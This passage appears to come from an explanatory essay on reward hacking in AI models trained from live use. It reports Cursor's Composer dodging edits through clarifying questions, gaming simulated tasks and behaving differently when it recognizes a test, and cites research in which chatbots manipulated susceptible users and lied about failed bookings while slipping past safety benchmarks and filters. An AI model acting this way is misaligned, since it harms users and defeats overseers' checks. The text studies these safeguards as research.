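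In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking was sometimes the right behavior, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. In Tab's simplified reward, the incentive to hold back ends once the chance of acceptance passes 25%, but because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and stabilized the editing rate by changing the reward function.

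The help chat could learn a similar habit, since a customer who gives up after a clarifying question also stays silent.

### The KL term in Composer's simulated training

The post on real-time RL lists evaluations and monitoring as safeguards but doesn't mention a KL penalty. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using KL divergence "for regularization" when training in simulated environments. The report says Cursor estimates the divergence with $k_1$, the plain log-ratio, because $k_3$ becomes extremely noisy when two policies are far apart.

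The report doesn't specify the reference policy or the coefficient, so the KL term could hold Composer near a fixed checkpoint or only near a recent version of itself. It also doesn't say whether the KL estimate goes into the reward or the loss. Shah and colleagues found that $k_1$ works as a penalty in the reward but not in the loss.

Composer developed unwanted habits in this simulated training too. It left long passages of reasoning in code comments, or used only the terminal. Cursor monitored for such behavior and added rewards to discourage it as needed. If the KL term was active in those runs, it was too weak to prevent either habit.

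For the next version, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a KL loss that, like other self-distillation, teaches corrections and doesn't hold the model near a vetted checkpoint. When the model makes a mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the system inserts a hint at that point and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint toward those with it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 otherwise followed the published Composer 2 recipe.

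Composer 2.5 also found new hacks in simulated tasks where it had to rebuild deleted features. In one, it worked out the format of a leftover type-checking cache and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both hacks with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

### Would a penalty have stopped the hacks?

Cursor hasn't published how often Composer asked questions or made broken calls, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a vetted version answers 10% of requests with a clarifying question, and live training raises this to 30%. If the wording of its questions and other replies stays the same, the KL is

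$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.15 \text{ nats per decision}.$$

The table compares this with other changes. The last column shows how large a reward advantage would produce each change at the penalized optimum.

| Change in Composer | KL per decision | Reward advantage needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions rise from 10% to 30% | 0.15 nats | 0.13 |
| Questions rise from 10% to 90% | 1.76 nats | 0.44 |
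| Broken calls on hard tasks rise from 1% to 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.46 |
| An act rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 30% | 3.53 nats | 1.30 |

Raising a behavior's frequency to 30% takes about 23 times as much KL when it starts at one in a million as when it starts at 10%. A penalty therefore protects least against habits the reference already has, and asking clarifying questions is one of them because Cursor wants the model to ask some. Vetting would not have helped either, since testers would have seen nothing wrong with a model that asked questions 10% of the time.

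Broken calls are probably rarer in a vetted model. But if one task in ten is hard, the change in the third row adds only 0.16 nats to the average KL divergence over all tasks, about as much as the shift to 30% questions.

A fixed KL penalty could still have limited the damage. Without one, an incentive that never reverses can push the editing rate toward zero. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 and a constant reward advantage of 0.13, questions would level off at about 30%. Cursor would have had more time to find the faulty reward, although a moderate shift might have been harder to notice than a steep fall.

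A tight budget of 0.01 nats per decision would limit the questions more, letting them rise from 10% to at most 14.5%. In principle, this budget leaves room for the reported improvement. If 80% of edits had previously stayed in the codebase, a relative gain of 2.28% could use as little as 0.001 nats. But real training also changes wording, style and the order of steps, and those changes use up the budget too, so a budget small enough to limit the questions might have blocked most of the improvement.

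The reference checkpoint would also have to stay fixed. Resetting it with each release, every five hours, could make a penalty fifty times weaker in just over ten days, according to Ackermann and colleagues' formula.

Changing the reward was the better fix for both hacks. Counting broken calls as failures removes the incentive to make them and leaves Composer free to change in other ways. But Cursor had to identify the hacks before it could change the reward, whereas a KL penalty also applies to hacks that nobody has found yet.

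### What evaluations and monitoring can catch

An evaluation before each release could catch some of this behavior. According to Cursor, the median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, so a model that asked questions instead of editing should do badly. But Cursor also has an "eager editing" evaluation, which tests whether the model leaves code alone when a user only asks a question. A model that edits less often would tend to do better on it.

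Models may also behave differently in tests than with customers. Cassano said in the interview that Composer sometimes recognizes a simulated environment and then tries tricks to earn more reward. Cursor runs its evaluations with a copy of the production software to make them realistic.

Jackson and colleagues describe the risk as an update that is worse than the previous version. But if this check compares each model only with its predecessor, small declines can add up over frequent releases. A five-hour cycle allows 33 releases a week, so a tolerated loss of 0.2 points per release could add up to 6.6 points in that time. Also comparing every release with the original vetted checkpoint would prevent this, at least for behavior that the evaluations measure.

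Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are a safeguard against reward hacking. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. Their argument is convincing for broken tool calls, which leave a programmer with nothing. It is less convincing when the user likes the bad behavior or can't see it.

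### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied those cases in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before Cursor's reports appeared. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, and simulated the users with other language models. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, later showed similar behavior.

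The conversations covered four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use. In the second, users tried to book flights or hotels, but the booking tool always returned an error the users couldn't see. The other two involved advice about risky actions and questions about politics. In each round, the simulated users rated the conversations. The top-rated sixteenth served as thumbs-up examples for training, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

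Within a few rounds, the models learned harmful ways to earn high ratings. The therapy chatbot encouraged users who wanted permission to relapse. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or questioned whether the user should travel.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behavior. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy experiment more realistic by having only some users reward it. The chatbot's notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

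The selection rule may have helped, because 2% of conversations could supply almost a third of the thumbs-up examples if all the susceptible users gave top ratings. Real feedback buttons might have a similar effect if the most pleased users press them most often.

The model learned to target susceptible users even when its notes didn't identify them as susceptible. In another version, with equal numbers of both groups, their notes differed only in a preference for red or blue, and the model learned the harmful behavior faster than before. When the notes and opening messages were identical, only the rest of the conversation could distinguish the groups, and the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

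Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), restrains the model without a separate KL penalty. It divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under a reference model, and the incentive to increase this ratio weakens as the ratio grows. A coefficient, also called β and set to 0.1 here, controls how soon this happens. If every round used the latest model as its reference, the restraint was reset each time. If every round used the original model, the harmful behavior developed despite a fixed reference. Williams and colleagues were not testing the effect of β, so the experiment doesn't show what a stronger restraint would have done.

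A company that tracked only average KL could miss such a change, as with the hospital callers. If the original model encouraged a relapse in 1 of 1,000 conversations with susceptible users and the trained model did so in all of them, the KL would be 6.9 nats in those conversations but only 0.14 nats averaged over all conversations. That average is slightly lower than the one for the illustrative rise in clarifying questions, although the harm is far greater.

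The company has both models, so it could instead calculate how much more likely each logged reply is under the new model than under the vetted one. In 10,000 conversations, about 200 would stand out with a log-ratio near 6.9. This works only if ordinary replies have changed little, because harmless changes in wording can add many nats to a long reply's log-ratio.

### Safeguards that failed in the simulations

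Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the targeted behavior. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding general safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores, which would have misled a company that relied on them.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. Like Composer's clarifying questions, this avoided the action that could earn a bad rating.

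One version of the filter used rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them, the same change that fixed Composer's broken tool calls. In the simulations, this version was not clearly better than the other filters. A program can recognize a broken tool call every time, but the filter often missed subtle steering, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors.

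These results show that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real customers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The models are also old and small by current standards. Cursor's experience supports only the narrower claim that a much more capable model in commercial use also learned to earn reward in unintended ways.

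### Limits in other systems that learn from use

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends that companies document what a deployed learning system controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how they measured its effects. Cursor covers much of this for Composer, but it keeps the reward secret and doesn't state how far a live model may move from an earlier checkpoint. The Tab post doesn't mention a KL penalty either.

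An open reproduction of Tab's method, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), explicitly states that it used no KL regularization. It relied instead on PPO's clipping and on a small learning rate, since a high one might make the model forget its earlier behavior. Both slow the drift but don't limit its total size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 on code completion and overtook a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series. But a language model simulated the users and supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the experiment couldn't show whether the trained model had learned to exploit its judge.

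Recommendation systems use other limits. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports production tests of two methods that train against a reward model. One adds a likelihood term, which keeps the model good at predicting recorded examples. The other restricts reward-based updates to examples where the reward model seems reliable. The paper found that higher reward-model scores did not necessarily increase user engagement. It cautions against ranking the two methods, because they were tested in different weeks of March and compared with different versions of the product.

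YouTube limits how much its recommender learns from actions that the previous policy rarely took. Training on old logs normally weights each example by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. An action whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 100 would get a weight of 10,000. YouTube caps the weights so that such examples don't dominate an update. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, YouTube reported that a live metric worsened by 0.5% when it loosened the cap. Meta trains its bidding policy conservatively on logged data because mistakes in live auctions are expensive.

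The survey also finds that companies usually let reinforcement learning control only a small part of a larger system. For example, a phone company could use customer feedback only to choose among help articles that staff have approved. Such a system could still learn to send everyone to the hotline, but it couldn't give out an account PIN, however strongly customers rewarded doing so.
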